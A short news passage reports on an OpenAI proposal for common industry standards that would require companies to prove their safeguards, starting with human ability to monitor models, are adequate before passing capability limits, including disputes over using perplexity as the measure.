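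Around the start of December 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed common standards under which every company would have to prove that its safeguards are adequate before its models pass an agreed capability limit. For the first limit, the proof would focus on whether people can still monitor what the models do. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits. It would measure capability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next part of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published its own figures, but they come from its internal code and outsiders can't verify them. An assessor with access to several companies could make the figures comparable by running one program on all their models, but they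 would still miss improvements from reasoning.
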